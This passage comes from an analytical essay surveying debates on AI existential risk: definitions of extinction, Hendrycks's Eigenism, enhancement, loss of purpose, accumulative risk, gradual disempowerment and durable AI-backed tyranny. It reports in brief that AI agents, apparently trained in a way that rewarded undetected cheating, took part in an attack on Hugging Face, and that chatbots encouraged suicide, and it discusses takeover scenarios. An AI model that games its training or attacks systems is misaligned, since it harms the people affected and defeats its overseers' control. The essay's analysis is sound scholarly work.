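Torres argues that public warnings about extinction can mislead because some of the people who issue them count posthuman descendants as "humanity". By that definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without "human extinction". In Salon's *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), Torres made this charge against some signatories of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. Torres later made it against Yudkowsky and Soares in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. That article distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it dies out without leaving posthuman descendants. Torres says that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about the second.

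Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of existential risk allow for successors to humanity, as both say openly. Convergence Analysis quotes part of Ord's reason, which is that humans are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) notes the breadth of Bostrom's definition but defines the risk more narrowly, as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Someone who reads only the headlines wouldn't know about these definitions. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres rightly contrasts the everyday meaning of "existential risk" (everyone dies) with the scholarly one (humanity fails to fulfil its long-term potential).

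The evidence about Yudkowsky is mixed. Torres quotes him telling the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he isn't worried about a better organism replacing him, only that the organism "won't be better". In another conversation he said he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed life, so he doesn't treat the survival of *Homo sapiens* as more important than everything else. But he added that this isn't the choice people face. He has also said he sees the case for letting existing people choose eternal youth without any upgrades to their brains, which suggests he cares what happens to them.

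In the most alarming quotation, Yudkowsky muses about clearing the humans off the Earth and leaving it as a park. Torres takes this to mean eliminating them, but Yudkowsky had just mentioned people's "sentiment" and could equally have meant that they might move away to preserve the planet. Torres also quotes no passage in which Yudkowsky or Soares defines "humanity" to include posthumans, and the most damaging remarks all come from Yudkowsky.

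The charge therefore holds for the future Yudkowsky hopes for, but not for the disaster he and Soares warn about in the book. In that disaster, every human dies and nothing they value replaces them, which is extinction by any definition. The difference would matter if alignment succeeded. Torres wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, whereas MIRI wrote in a 2024 report that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic. People who support a ban to save *Homo sapiens* may find that some of their allies want to lift it later.

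Hendrycks describes two terms that separate these concerns. According to AI Frontiers, Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes used "x-risk" for existential threats to Earth-originating intelligent life, which includes AI, and "hx-risk" for existential threats to humans alone. The table shows how the terms apply to four futures.

| Future | Torres's terms | Existential catastrophe on Greaves's impartial view? | Does the danger count as hx-risk? |
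|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and no intelligent life follows | Terminal and final extinction | Yes | Yes |
| An unfeeling AI kills everyone and creates no one | Terminal and final, unless the AI counts as a descendant | Yes | Yes |
| An unfeeling AI kills everyone, then creates vast numbers of happy digital minds | Terminal; whether it is final depends on who counts as a descendant | Not necessarily | Yes |
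| People slowly give way to happy posthuman descendants | Terminal only | Not necessarily | Yes, unless the descendants count as human |

Under Bostrom's wording, the event in the second row would not strictly be the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, because the unfeeling AI that killed everyone would itself be intelligent and come from Earth. It would still be an existential catastrophe under the other half of his definition, because it would destroy the potential for desirable development. Greaves avoids this problem by requiring sentience.

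Hendrycks says the institute used the distinction to play down the harm of human extinction. People may have used it that way, but the term "hx-risk" could equally be used to emphasize that harm. Someone who thinks that replacement by happy machines would be a disaster needs a word for the danger, because Bostrom's definition of "existential risk" doesn't cover it.

### Eigenism

A new word doesn't explain why humans should matter more than equally happy successors. In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) offers a theory that would. He starts from Parfit's idea that what matters in personal identity comes in degrees. A person or an AI is a pattern of information, including memories, values and relationships, and other people carry parts of that pattern. An agent should care about each being's well-being in proportion to how much of the agent's own pattern that being carries. In symbols, the agent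 tries to maximise

S = Σ *c* × *w*,

where *w* is a being's well-being and *c* is its "connectedness" to the agent, a number from 0 to 1. An egoist sets *c* at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, and a utilitarian gives everyone the same *c*. Hendrycks wants something in between.

One finds *c* by dividing the credit for each piece of information equally among everyone who holds it. Suppose that a world contains ten people, and that the pattern of one of them, Anna, consists of ten equal pieces of information. Six are memories that only she has. She shares two with her husband, and everyone holds the last two, a language and some general knowledge.

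| Person | Credit for Anna's ten pieces | Connectedness to Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 + 2/2 + 2/10 = 7.2 | 0.72 |
| Her husband | 2/2 + 2/10 = 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Each of the other eight people | 2/10 = 0.2 | 0.02 |

The total comes to 1, because 0.72 + 0.12 + 8 × 0.02 = 1. If everyone has a well-being of 10, S is also 10.

Now suppose AI systems replace all ten people. The AIs have learned the language and the general knowledge but share no history with anyone, and each has a well-being of 40. Between them they carry two of Anna's ten pieces, so their total connectedness to her is 0.2 and S falls to 0.2 × 40 = 8. It would be 8 whether there were ten AIs or ten trillion, because they would all share the same 0.2. A utilitarian who added up well-being would find that even ten AIs had raised the total from 100 to 400. By Anna's measure, the replacement is a loss however many AIs there are.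 Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to a whole community, whose pattern includes its laws, history and mutual trust.

This protection has a limit that Hendrycks doesn't emphasise. His formula caps how much numbers count, but not how happy each AI can be. If each of the AIs in the example had a well-being above 50, S would rise above 10 and Anna's own measure would favour replacing everyone. Hendrycks considers a "utility monster", an AI so good at turning resources into bliss that a utilitarian would give it everything, and replies that a city owes nothing to a being with no connection to its shared life. But an AI that learned from human writing would have at least a small connection, and multiplying that by enough bliss would still give a large total.

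Patterns also matter more than bodies in this theory. A digital copy with all of Anna's memories would have most of what makes her Anna, and Hendrycks holds that the hardware running a mind doesn't entirely determine its identity. He says he isn't proposing to replace embodied people with simulations. Still, a civilisation of faithful digital copies would have lost much less by his measure than by that of someone who values *Homo sapiens* as a species.

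### Whether Eigenism licenses tribalism

A theory on which people should care more about those who resemble them could be used to justify favouring their own race or nation. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, one commenter asks whether such a theory makes sexism right, since people often seem more closely connected to others of the same gender. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, the fullest critique, describes two strangers who are alike except that one shares the agent's favourite colour. By Hendrycks's reasoning, the agent has slightly more reason to help that stranger, which the critique rejects as absurd.

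Hendrycks replies that shared characteristics such as race give people only negligible reasons to care about each other. Millions or billions of people share them, so each person's part of the credit is tiny, whereas a private history with a spouse counts for a great deal. He therefore denies that Eigenism is "classic tribalism". He adds that strangers together matter enough to justify policies that help millions of them. He considers the reasons not to harm anyone stronger still, because everyone benefits from living in a society that condemns cruelty.

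Hendrycks's own estimates partly undermine this reply. He puts connectedness at 0.093 for a spouse, 7.5 × 10⁻¹² for a stranger from the same culture and 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ for a foreign stranger. Both figures for strangers are negligible beside the spouse's, but if someone can save only one of the two strangers, the one from the same culture counts about twelve times as much as the foreign one. Governments constantly choose between groups of strangers. Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative, and better ones might narrow the gap, but any measure of shared information will tend to favour people with a shared culture.

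The same table gives a family dog a connectedness of 0.0038, more than three-quarters of the 0.0049 for all 7.8 billion foreign strangers combined. A person's connectedness to themselves is roughly 900 billion times their connectedness to one foreign stranger. (The critique gives this ratio as 360 billion, which doesn't match the paper's figures.) Few people who love their families more than strangers would accept weights this unequal.

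The critique also points out that, under Eigenism, creating many more copies of a person who is already being tortured would barely matter, because the copies would share the concern that the original already received. Hendrycks designed this sharing to stop trillions of contented AIs from outweighing humanity, but it discounts the suffering of copies in the same way.

These objections weaken Eigenism more than the conviction behind it. People can believe that humans should not give way to happier machines without accepting a formula for how much everyone matters. Defenders of impartiality can reply that such convictions have been wrong before. One commenter in the thread notes that slave owners would also have disliked the conclusions of impartial reasoning. The comparison has some force, but slave owners were defending their power over other people, while someone who opposes replacement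 may only want people to go on living.

### Enhancement and merger with machines

People could also lose their identity by changing too much, as in Amodei's examples of failed intelligence enhancement and uploaded minds. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a September 2026 guide to the debate, mentions speculation that AI systems might keep humans as pets or bioengineer them into something new. People redesigned by an AI against their will are victims in much the same way as a tyrant's subjects, but it is much harder to identify a victim when people choose to redesign themselves.

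Voluntary changes can add up to an outcome nobody chose. Parents might give their children faster minds because other parents were doing so, and after several generations there might be no unaltered people left. Social pressure could also lead parents to alter their children. Torres reports in Truthdig that Yudkowsky has questioned whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have "transhuman" ones. If that opinion became common, parents who preferred an ordinary child would face disapproval, even if the law left them free to choose.

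Bostrom doesn't regard the disappearance of unaltered humans as a catastrophe in itself, and Greaves includes genetically enhanced posthumans among the successors that could replace humans without catastrophe. On their view, the new people's lives matter regardless of their species. A critic of enhancement has to explain what was lost if the new people are glad to be as they are. Their satisfaction doesn't show that nothing was lost, because an enhancement could also make people content with whatever it had done to them.

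Hendrycks answers by judging the change from the point of view of the person who makes it. He calls a change growth if it preserves enough of the earlier pattern, and self-betrayal if it replaces too much. Suppose Anna has a well-being of 10, which she counts in full because her present self preserves all of her pattern. One enhancement would preserve 90% of her pattern and raise her well-being to 20. It is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 to her, so she should accept it. Another would preserve only 30% and raise her well-being to 30. It is worth 0.3 × 30 = 9 to her, less than the 10 she has now, so she should refuse it, even though the resulting person would have three times her current well-being.

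This captures the fear that the benefits of a radical enhancement would go to somebody else, but it also makes Hendrycks's theory count against ordinary change. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* describes someone about to move abroad to a good but very different life. Eigenism could imply that this person should instead spend the rest of their life in a simulation of the old one, because that would preserve more of the pattern. People change a great deal between the ages of five and fifty, and few of them regret it, so similarity to one's earlier self can't be the whole test. It also seems to matter whether people understand the change, make it at a pace they can absorb, and could still refuse.

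### Loss of purpose

People could remain alive, free and physically unharmed and still lose their sense of purpose. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, lists this "ikigai risk" alongside existential risk and suffering risk. He says it wouldn't be obvious what people could still contribute once superintelligence existed. Grey and Segerie also describe ikigai risk.

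Ziesche and Yampolskiy, in *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI*, describe ikigai, or purpose in life, as important for happiness and longevity. They expect AI to disrupt how people spend their time and therefore which purposes are open to them. IAI's *The Japanese philosophy that could save us from AI* suggests that losing one's ikigai could hurt more than losing a job. The two losses often go together, but either can happen without the other. An unemployed man may still live for his garden, and a surgeon who keeps her salary may lose her purpose when a machine operates better than she can.

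A related fear is enfeeblement, in which people gradually hand over decisions until they can no longer direct their future or even understand it. The Hindustan Times guide compares this to the film *WALL-E*, where humans drift about on a spaceship while machines look after them. Enfeebled people may not feel that their lives are empty, so a happiness survey wouldn't detect the problem. But they have lost the ability to govern themselves, and they would be helpless if the machines failed or turned against them. Loss of purpose differs from enfeeblement because it can harm people who are still able to take charge again.

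Religious writers often describe the harm in terms of dignity. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial intelligence issued by two Vatican departments in January 2025, holds that a person's worth rests on a dignity that comes from being created in the image of God, not on skills or achievements. If so, AI can't make people worthless by outperforming them. The argument is also a direct reply to successionists. Greaves explains why humans matter by pointing to abilities that machines might one day have to a greater degree, but on the Vatican's account, greater ability wouldn't entitle a machine to take a person's place. People who don't share the religious premise can still accept a similar conclusion, since most already believe that a newborn baby matters as much as a professor.

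The dignity argument is less useful for predicting how people would cope without work, because someone can have full dignity and still be miserable. However, the note treats work as part of a good human life and repeats Pope Francis's warning against letting technology increasingly replace it. That warning assumes people need to do useful work, not just stay active.

Bostrom questions this assumption in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*. He imagines a "solved world", where technology meets every practical need, and concedes that people would lose more than their jobs. They wouldn't have to exercise if a pill could keep them fit, or study if a machine could put knowledge into their heads, and machines might be better than parents at parts of raising children. Yet he thinks people could still have pleasure, rich experience and activities they value for their own sake. They could also take on goals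 that require their own effort, such as reaching a summit on foot. Traditions and personal ties could supply further tasks that a machine can't do for them, such as attending a father's funeral.

*Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, by Ziesche and Yampolskiy, begins with a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* about a character who spent sixty-seven years studying the human brain and then wrote more than three hundred comic operas that nobody needed. Whether readers find such a life wonderful or sad probably depends on how much their own sense of purpose comes from being needed by other people.

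Bostrom's reply works well against the claim that meaning requires paid employment, since many retired people live full lives. It is less convincing about the meaning people get from being needed. A nurse may find meaning in her work because her patients would suffer without her, and a hobby can't replace that if a machine gives them better care. His reply also assumes that people in the solved world are secure and have a share of its wealth. People who lost their income along with their work would have more urgent problems than finding meaning.

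### Whether identity is a third category

One way to test whether loss of human identity is a separate harm is to imagine each feared outcome without killing or coercion and see what remains. Replacement by machines fails this test because it is still extinction. If every member of *Homo sapiens* is dead, humans are extinct, even if they all died peacefully and left happy machines behind. Successionists and their critics can agree on this and still disagree about whether it is bad, because they disagree about whether the point of preventing extinction is to protect the human species or any beings who live well.

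Forced alteration similarly belongs with oppression because the people who undergo it can't refuse. Voluntary alteration is harder to place. If everyone's descendants gradually became a new species, *Homo sapiens* would no longer exist, but it would be strange to put this in the same category as a plague that killed everyone. It wouldn't be oppression either, unless social pressure left people without a real choice. The remaining concern is about human continuity, which neither the extinction category nor the oppression category was designed to cover.

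Loss of purpose passes the test most clearly, because it could affect people who are alive, free and unaltered, but it may not be as bad as extinction. If a good future scores 100 and a safe but aimless one scores 60, the loss of 40 is too small to be an existential catastrophe even on Greaves's lower threshold of 50%. The 60 is invented, and the true figure would depend on what makes a life go well. Someone who values only pleasant experience might put the aimless future close to 100 if its people were happy, while someone who thinks achievement is most of what matters might put it at 20 and call its arrival an existential catastrophe. Greaves allows that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could count too.

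Most of what people call loss of identity belongs either to a dispute about extinction or to a form of oppression. The rest is voluntary change and lost purpose. These two still deserve separate attention because someone could prevent every killing and every coup without preventing either. They are also the hardest harms to justify preventing by law. A government that stopped willing adults from altering themselves, or made them do work a machine could do better, would restrict their freedom for the sake of an idea of human life they might not share.

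## The case for putting present and accumulating harms first

AI is already hurting people, and some writers think the debate about extinction pays too little attention to that. Some of them consider extinction so unlikely that discussing it takes time away from stopping people who use AI against others. Others think ordinary harms could add up to an existential catastrophe, so preventing them would also protect humanity's future.

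### The claim that extinction is a distraction

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI, and Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, an essay for the magazine Liberal Currents, Grossman (2026) grants that existential risk deserves some attention, but he thinks apocalyptic fantasies can be "a useful distraction" for people who oppose the proven ways of dealing with a disruptive technology.

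His examples all have identifiable victims. He blames over-reliance on AI targeting for an American strike in Iran that hit an elementary school and killed more than 100 children. He reports that Israeli officers felt absolved of killing civilians because a machine had chosen the target. He also cites an insurer that allegedly used an error-prone model to deny claims, and chatbots that have encouraged people to kill themselves.

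Few of these cases involve someone who set out to do harm with AI. Grossman thinks many of the problems arise because people overrate the technology, which makes the problems closer to negligence than to misuse. His list supports the broad claim that, with present harms, investigators can establish what happened and who was responsible, and nobody needs a forecast to know that the harm is real.

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026), a technology journalist at VentureBeat, worries more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others than about AI killing everyone. He expects any AI powerful enough to end humanity to be intelligent enough to value it. If he is wrong, he thinks people would have comparably powerful AI on their side. Many researchers would reject the first reason because they think an AI could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any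 goal, an idea Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. The second reason assumes that developers will have aligned at least some of the most powerful systems.

Franzen still sees great value in political and industrial cooperation on AI safety. He ranks the dangers without claiming that concern about one reduces concern about another, and his ranking could be right even if talk of extinction didn't distract anyone from other harms.

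Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal argue that fears of autonomous AI have "diverted time and attention" from the ways people might misuse it. They have spent much of their careers criticising apocalyptic predictions about the environment. They attribute the attack on Hugging Face to training that had rewarded undetected cheating, followed by tests with huge computing budgets, weak containment and OpenAI's usual commercial safeguards switched off. They think the agents repeated what had worked before and had no will of their own.

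That account is compatible with the fear it is meant to calm, because MIRI's argument requires only that training produce behaviour the developers didn't intend, which is what the Breakthrough Journal describes. The argument doesn't depend on consciousness or free will. The two writers also call misalignment incoherent, because people apply the word both when a model obeys a request for a bioweapon and when it disobeys an instruction not to hack. Counting obedience to a malicious user as misuse mostly resolves this. Their other objection, that people disagree about which human interests an AI should serve, is harder to answer.

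The same essay makes a better argument about how severe a danger must be to warrant concern. It discusses a 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation, on whether AI could cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war as a route because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though a war might still kill hundreds of millions or even billions. The Breakthrough Journal concludes that extinction is the wrong test for AI safety. Someone who accepts Parfit's view that the last deaths matter most could keep extinction as a separate category and still agree that a government shouldn't ignore a danger just because some people would survive it.

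### Finite attention

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that if extinction from AI becomes a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as the Center for AI Safety's statement urged, other problems must get less attention. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. The problems they think likely to be neglected include privacy, biased decisions, misuse by authoritarian governments and AI's effect on workers.

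They also fear that rules written for superintelligence could obstruct other rules. Restricting the open release of models might prevent a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI companies less transparent and help a few of them become monopolies. This problem would remain even if attention were unlimited.

Their case for giving extinction risk a low priority depends on extinction being very unlikely. They argue that species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and that AI can do none of these on its own. People supply its electricity and chips. AI could do without people only if mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making were all automated, and people would have many chances to intervene before that happened, which the essay calls "checkpoints".

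A checkpoint helps only if people notice when something passes it. They may not always notice, since OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face only afterwards. But an economy that no longer needed human workers would be much harder to miss than a hidden computer attack. The more serious worry is that people would see it coming and continue because each step made money.

Richards and colleagues also compare the case for prioritising extinction with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is infinite, so the feared outcome outweighs everything else. They mention asteroids as a known existential risk on which society sensibly spends rather little. The comparison works against arguments from a minute probability, but not against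 Hubinger's, because a 10% chance of death within ten years would alarm most people even if the harm were finite. The disagreement is therefore about the probability, which can't be settled by pointing out that attention is limited.

They object to ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, but they don't want research on it to stop. They expect some of that research to be useful soon, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour that no engineer intended.

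### Evidence on diversion

The argument that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms assumes that the total amount of attention is fixed, but an alarming subject can also increase it. Suppose a legislature spends 100 hours a year on AI, all on present harms. If extinction takes up 30 of those hours, 70 are left for present harms. But if the warnings persuade legislators to spend 150 hours on AI, including 30 on extinction, present harms get 120. Only evidence can show which case is closer to the truth.

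In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* in the journal PNAS. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then measured how much participants worried about different dangers.

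Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which suggests that fear of extinction does not crowd out other fears. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

The experiments are good evidence about short-term effects on ordinary people's opinions, but they don't measure the effects of years of coverage or any effects on budgets or legislation. People answering a survey can be very worried about every danger at once, but a funder can't give the same money to two projects. Richards and colleagues were mainly concerned with choices like the funder's, so the experiments don't refute their claim, though it still lacks direct evidence. A proper test would follow research grants or bills over time and check whether those on present harms became rarer as those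 on extinction became more common.

A September 2026 poll is consistent with the experiments. Franzen reports that Blue Rose Research surveyed about 2,300 people and found that 64% considered it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, while 80% expected extensive job losses within five to ten years. Many people therefore held both worries during a week of unusually intense talk about extinction. But one poll can't show that either worry affected the other, and critics have accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI.

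Grossman's version of the argument is about motive, which surveys of the public can't test. A company or politician could use talk of superintelligence to avoid rules on insurance or targeting, and someone could also use present harms to delay rules on superintelligence. Either tactic would be a reason to distrust whoever used it, but it wouldn't be evidence of how dangerous the technology is.

### Whether fear of misuse replaces fear of AI

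People who worry about misuse don't have to dismiss the danger of AI acting on its own. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides some evidence on how often they dismiss it. The researchers analysed almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately broke down what each guest said about AI's risks into what the researchers call "reasoning chains", each made up of a conclusion and its supporting premises. A third model compared the results and produced a final version.

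The podcast's guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Both optimists and pessimists cite human misuse. Twelve optimistic lines of reasoning use it, or other social harms, to play down the danger from AI itself. Eight hold that AI systems are tools with no will of their own, so any danger to civilisation comes from the people who direct them. The other four hold that the real risk is AI amplifying existing problems such as fraud and inequality, and that catastrophe from human-level AI is speculative or far away. The robotics researcher Sergey Levine, for instance, thought current risks came more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from systems that were too capable.

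Sixteen pessimistic chains instead include human choices among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. In seven of them, a few organisations or states use powerful AI to control whole populations, perhaps permanently. In three, AI helps malicious people cause civilisation-scale destruction. In another, companies could openly release powerful models before anyone has aligned them, so a human decision would lead to a loss of control over AI.

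Someone who fears misuse can therefore also take autonomous risk seriously. Koçak and colleagues describe the difference as whether misuse "displaces or compounds" autonomous risk. But most of the sixteen chains don't explicitly combine the two dangers, and a guest who fears an AI-backed dictatorship may have no firm opinion about AI takeover.

The diversion argument is rare in these interviews. Four guests each give an optimistic chain in which fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions and crowds out more concrete concerns. One pessimistic chain also includes the complaint that speculation about a machine uprising obscures present dangers. By comparison, ten optimistic chains include the claim that nobody has a credible path to superintelligence in the near future. The researchers compared opposing chains and identified the independent points where they disagreed. About two-thirds of those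 points concerned causes or forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. That suggests many of the optimists would change their priorities if somebody convinced them that the danger was likely.

These counts describe the arguments people made on one podcast, whose host chose the guests. A guest can contribute several chains, and a chain doesn't represent everything that guest believes. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 sampled chains without reservation, so the extraction seems reliable. That check didn't cover how the models grouped similar chains or how the researchers matched the groups to questions. A different grouping could easily change a split of twelve to sixteen.

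### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that existential and social risks are more closely connected than most people in the debate assume. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, she distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligence causes the catastrophe in one abrupt, large-scale event. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

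A superintelligence seeking more computing power could work through finance, manufacturing and energy at once, with each gain making the next easier. Harm can also accumulate from many AI systems that each damage only part of society, because damage to one part weakens others. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, where no single emission matters much but the total can change the climate irreversibly.

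She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a 2040 scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, AI assistants run much of daily life and household devices are all online. AI-generated propaganda adapts to each person so well that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals have hijacked many household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks, a little more effectively each time. Small private laboratories are using AI to design deadlier pathogens.

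In the scenario, governments of all kinds watch their citizens, who censor themselves in case they are being watched. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and too few new ones have replaced them. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and trading programs react to one another so fast that markets are fragile. Nobody considers any one of these problems a threat to human survival, but society then collapses in stages.

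1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at the same time, leaving billions of people in the dark.
2. Financial markets, which AI has already made unstable, crash.
3. People protest and riot as services fail. Years of disinformation have taught them to distrust one another and the authorities, which makes it harder to restore order.
4. Minor faults in AI systems become serious under the strain and spread the disruption to hospitals and communications.
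5. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a common response.
6. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, in which states and armed groups may use AI weapons without legal restraint, and civilisation may never recover.

Harms that look minor could greatly increase existential risk as they accumulate. Suppose that a long blackout ends in permanent collapse only if the financial system, public communication and government all fail too. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of collapse is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If years of fraud, disinformation and distrust raise each chance to 50%, the chance of collapse rises to 0.5³, or 12.5%. Returning just one of the three to 10% would lower it to 2.5%, so someone who worked only on disinformation would be reducing existential risk. These probabilities are invented, and in reality one failure would make the others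 more likely.

The scenario has weaknesses. It assumes that nearly every social harm gets much worse over fifteen years and that societies hardly adapt, so it goes well beyond the harms people can see today. The engineered pathogens play no part in the collapse, although they could kill far more people than a blackout. The case for an existential catastrophe also depends mostly on the last stage, because humanity might survive the terrible crisis described in the earlier stages.

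To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects, Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected. She points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can become global, but most economies recovered within a few years. Connections can also speed up recovery, since a country that still has electricity can send engineers and equipment to one that doesn't. Her answer is therefore more convincing about how far a collapse would spread than about whether it would last.

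She also considers the objection that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. She replies that the real world is complicated, and that people can use a model that reflects this to decide what to monitor. She would like bodies for different sectors to share data on AI's effects, as financial regulators do to detect a developing crisis, alongside central controls on the most advanced systems. But she leaves open how anyone would know that society was close to a dangerous threshold. Until somebody can specify one, almost any bad news could count as evidence for the hypothesis, and improvements would not refute it. She suggests computer simulations as the next step.

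A more modest version of her argument can succeed even if the MISTER scenario is unlikely. Societies with trustworthy institutions probably cope better with every kind of disaster, including an attack by a misaligned AI, so even someone who thinks a superintelligence is the main danger has a reason to work on present harms.

### Gradual disempowerment

The catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes requires society to break down. In 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, including Critch's collaborator David Krueger, described one in which society keeps functioning but stops serving people's interests. Their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a coup, an AI takeover or a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

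The argument starts from the reasons large social systems serve people at all. People steer these systems openly, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, which gives companies and governments a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. AI could weaken both kinds of influence by doing the work people now do.

People matter to the economy as workers and as customers. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains an advantage, so its competitors have to do the same. As wages shrink, workers have less to spend, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want. Companies could eventually do most of their trade with one another. Output might still grow quickly, and the usual economic statistics would then look excellent.

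Culture has always depended on people to create ideas and pass them on, so an idea that badly harmed everyone who held it would usually run out of people to spread it. If AI systems write most of what people read and provide much of their company, ideas can spread because they hold attention or suit the systems that produce them. People's opinions would then have less and less to do with their own experience or interests.

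The state would also need people less, for the reasons Ball gives. Ball fears what a small group of humans would do once it no longer depended on the public. In gradual disempowerment, however, the remaining officials may lose influence too, because they rely on AI for information they can't check and for decisions they can't make fast enough themselves.

When people lose influence over the economy, the state or public opinion, they lose influence over the others faster. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has good reason to favour them over its unemployed citizens. Those companies can pay for lobbying and for content that presents their dominance as normal or desirable. People who accept that message are less likely to vote for limits on AI, and automation then goes further. In principle, a strong state could correct the economy, or public opinion could correct the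 state, but only if people have kept their influence somewhere.

An invented example shows why the links between the systems matter. Suppose people's influence over each of the three systems starts at 100 and falls by 2% a year. If the systems are linked, the yearly rate of decline also rises by one percentage point for every ten points of influence people have lost in the other systems.

| Years | Influence left if the systems are separate | Influence left if they are linked |
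|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 | 73 |
| 20 | 67 | 38 |
| 30 | 55 | 14 |

After ten years the two cases look similar, and someone measuring only one system might see no cause for alarm. After thirty years people have about a quarter as much influence in the linked case as in the other. Real losses need not follow this pattern, and people might react long before year thirty. The example shows only that losses that start slowly can speed up later.

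### Whether owners and voters could keep control

The main objection is that people could stop working without giving up power, because AI systems aligned with their users would do what people told them to. Shareholders would still own the companies and could tell the AI that ran them to stop. Voters could still tax the profits, share them out, and require humans to make certain decisions. AI might also warn people that they were losing influence and suggest what to do about it.

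People who put accumulating harms first argue that an AI can obey its user perfectly while the wider system stops serving people. Each company's AI would be aligned with that company, which has to compete. An owner who insisted on understanding every major decision would be slower than a rival who let the AI decide, and might go out of business. Owners would keep the right to intervene but could rarely use it without losing ground to rivals. Voters could change the rules for every company in their country at once, but other countries might not follow, and a government might fear falling behind them in wealth or military strength.

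Ball's warning about written limits applies to property as well as votes, since a landlord can evict a tenant only if courts and police will back him. This part of the reply is weaker for the early years, when people still have most of their influence and could write protections into law. A society that gave every citizen a stake in AI companies while workers could still strike would start from a much stronger position than one that waited until they had no bargaining power.

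The objection is strongest for large owners. If a few hundred people own most of the AI and can direct it, humans still control the machines, but everyone else has lost influence to those few hundred. This is the concentration of power that Ball and Davidson fear, reached through markets instead of a coup. For gradual disempowerment to affect humanity as a whole, competition would have to wear down the owners' control too, and nobody has yet shown that it would. Whether it does may depend on whether the owners can agree to slow down, which would be easier for a few hundred people than for thousands of competing firms.

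## Whether a tyranny backed by AI could be permanent

A tyranny that people eventually overthrow is a disaster humanity can recover from, whether it began with a coup or with a slow drift of power towards a few owners. Only a permanent tyranny belongs in the same category as extinction. No regime has existed long enough to prove that one could last forever, so any argument about permanence depends on what weakened earlier regimes and whether AI would remove those weaknesses.

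### How earlier totalitarian regimes ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes had to be short-lived. By "totalitarian" he means regimes that try to remake human nature, with an official ideology, a single ruling party and police terror. The main ones did not last long, although ordinary authoritarian governments have often been durable. Caplan concludes that the totalitarian regimes could have lasted much longer.

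Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so a more cautious Hitler might have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, and their regimes softened under the leaders who followed. Khrushchev freed most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers and killed far fewer people than Stalin had. Decades later, Gorbachev's moderate reforms escaped his control and the country broke up. In China, Deng Xiaoping effectively returned farming to private hands. China remained a dictatorship, but Caplan no longer counts it as totalitarian.

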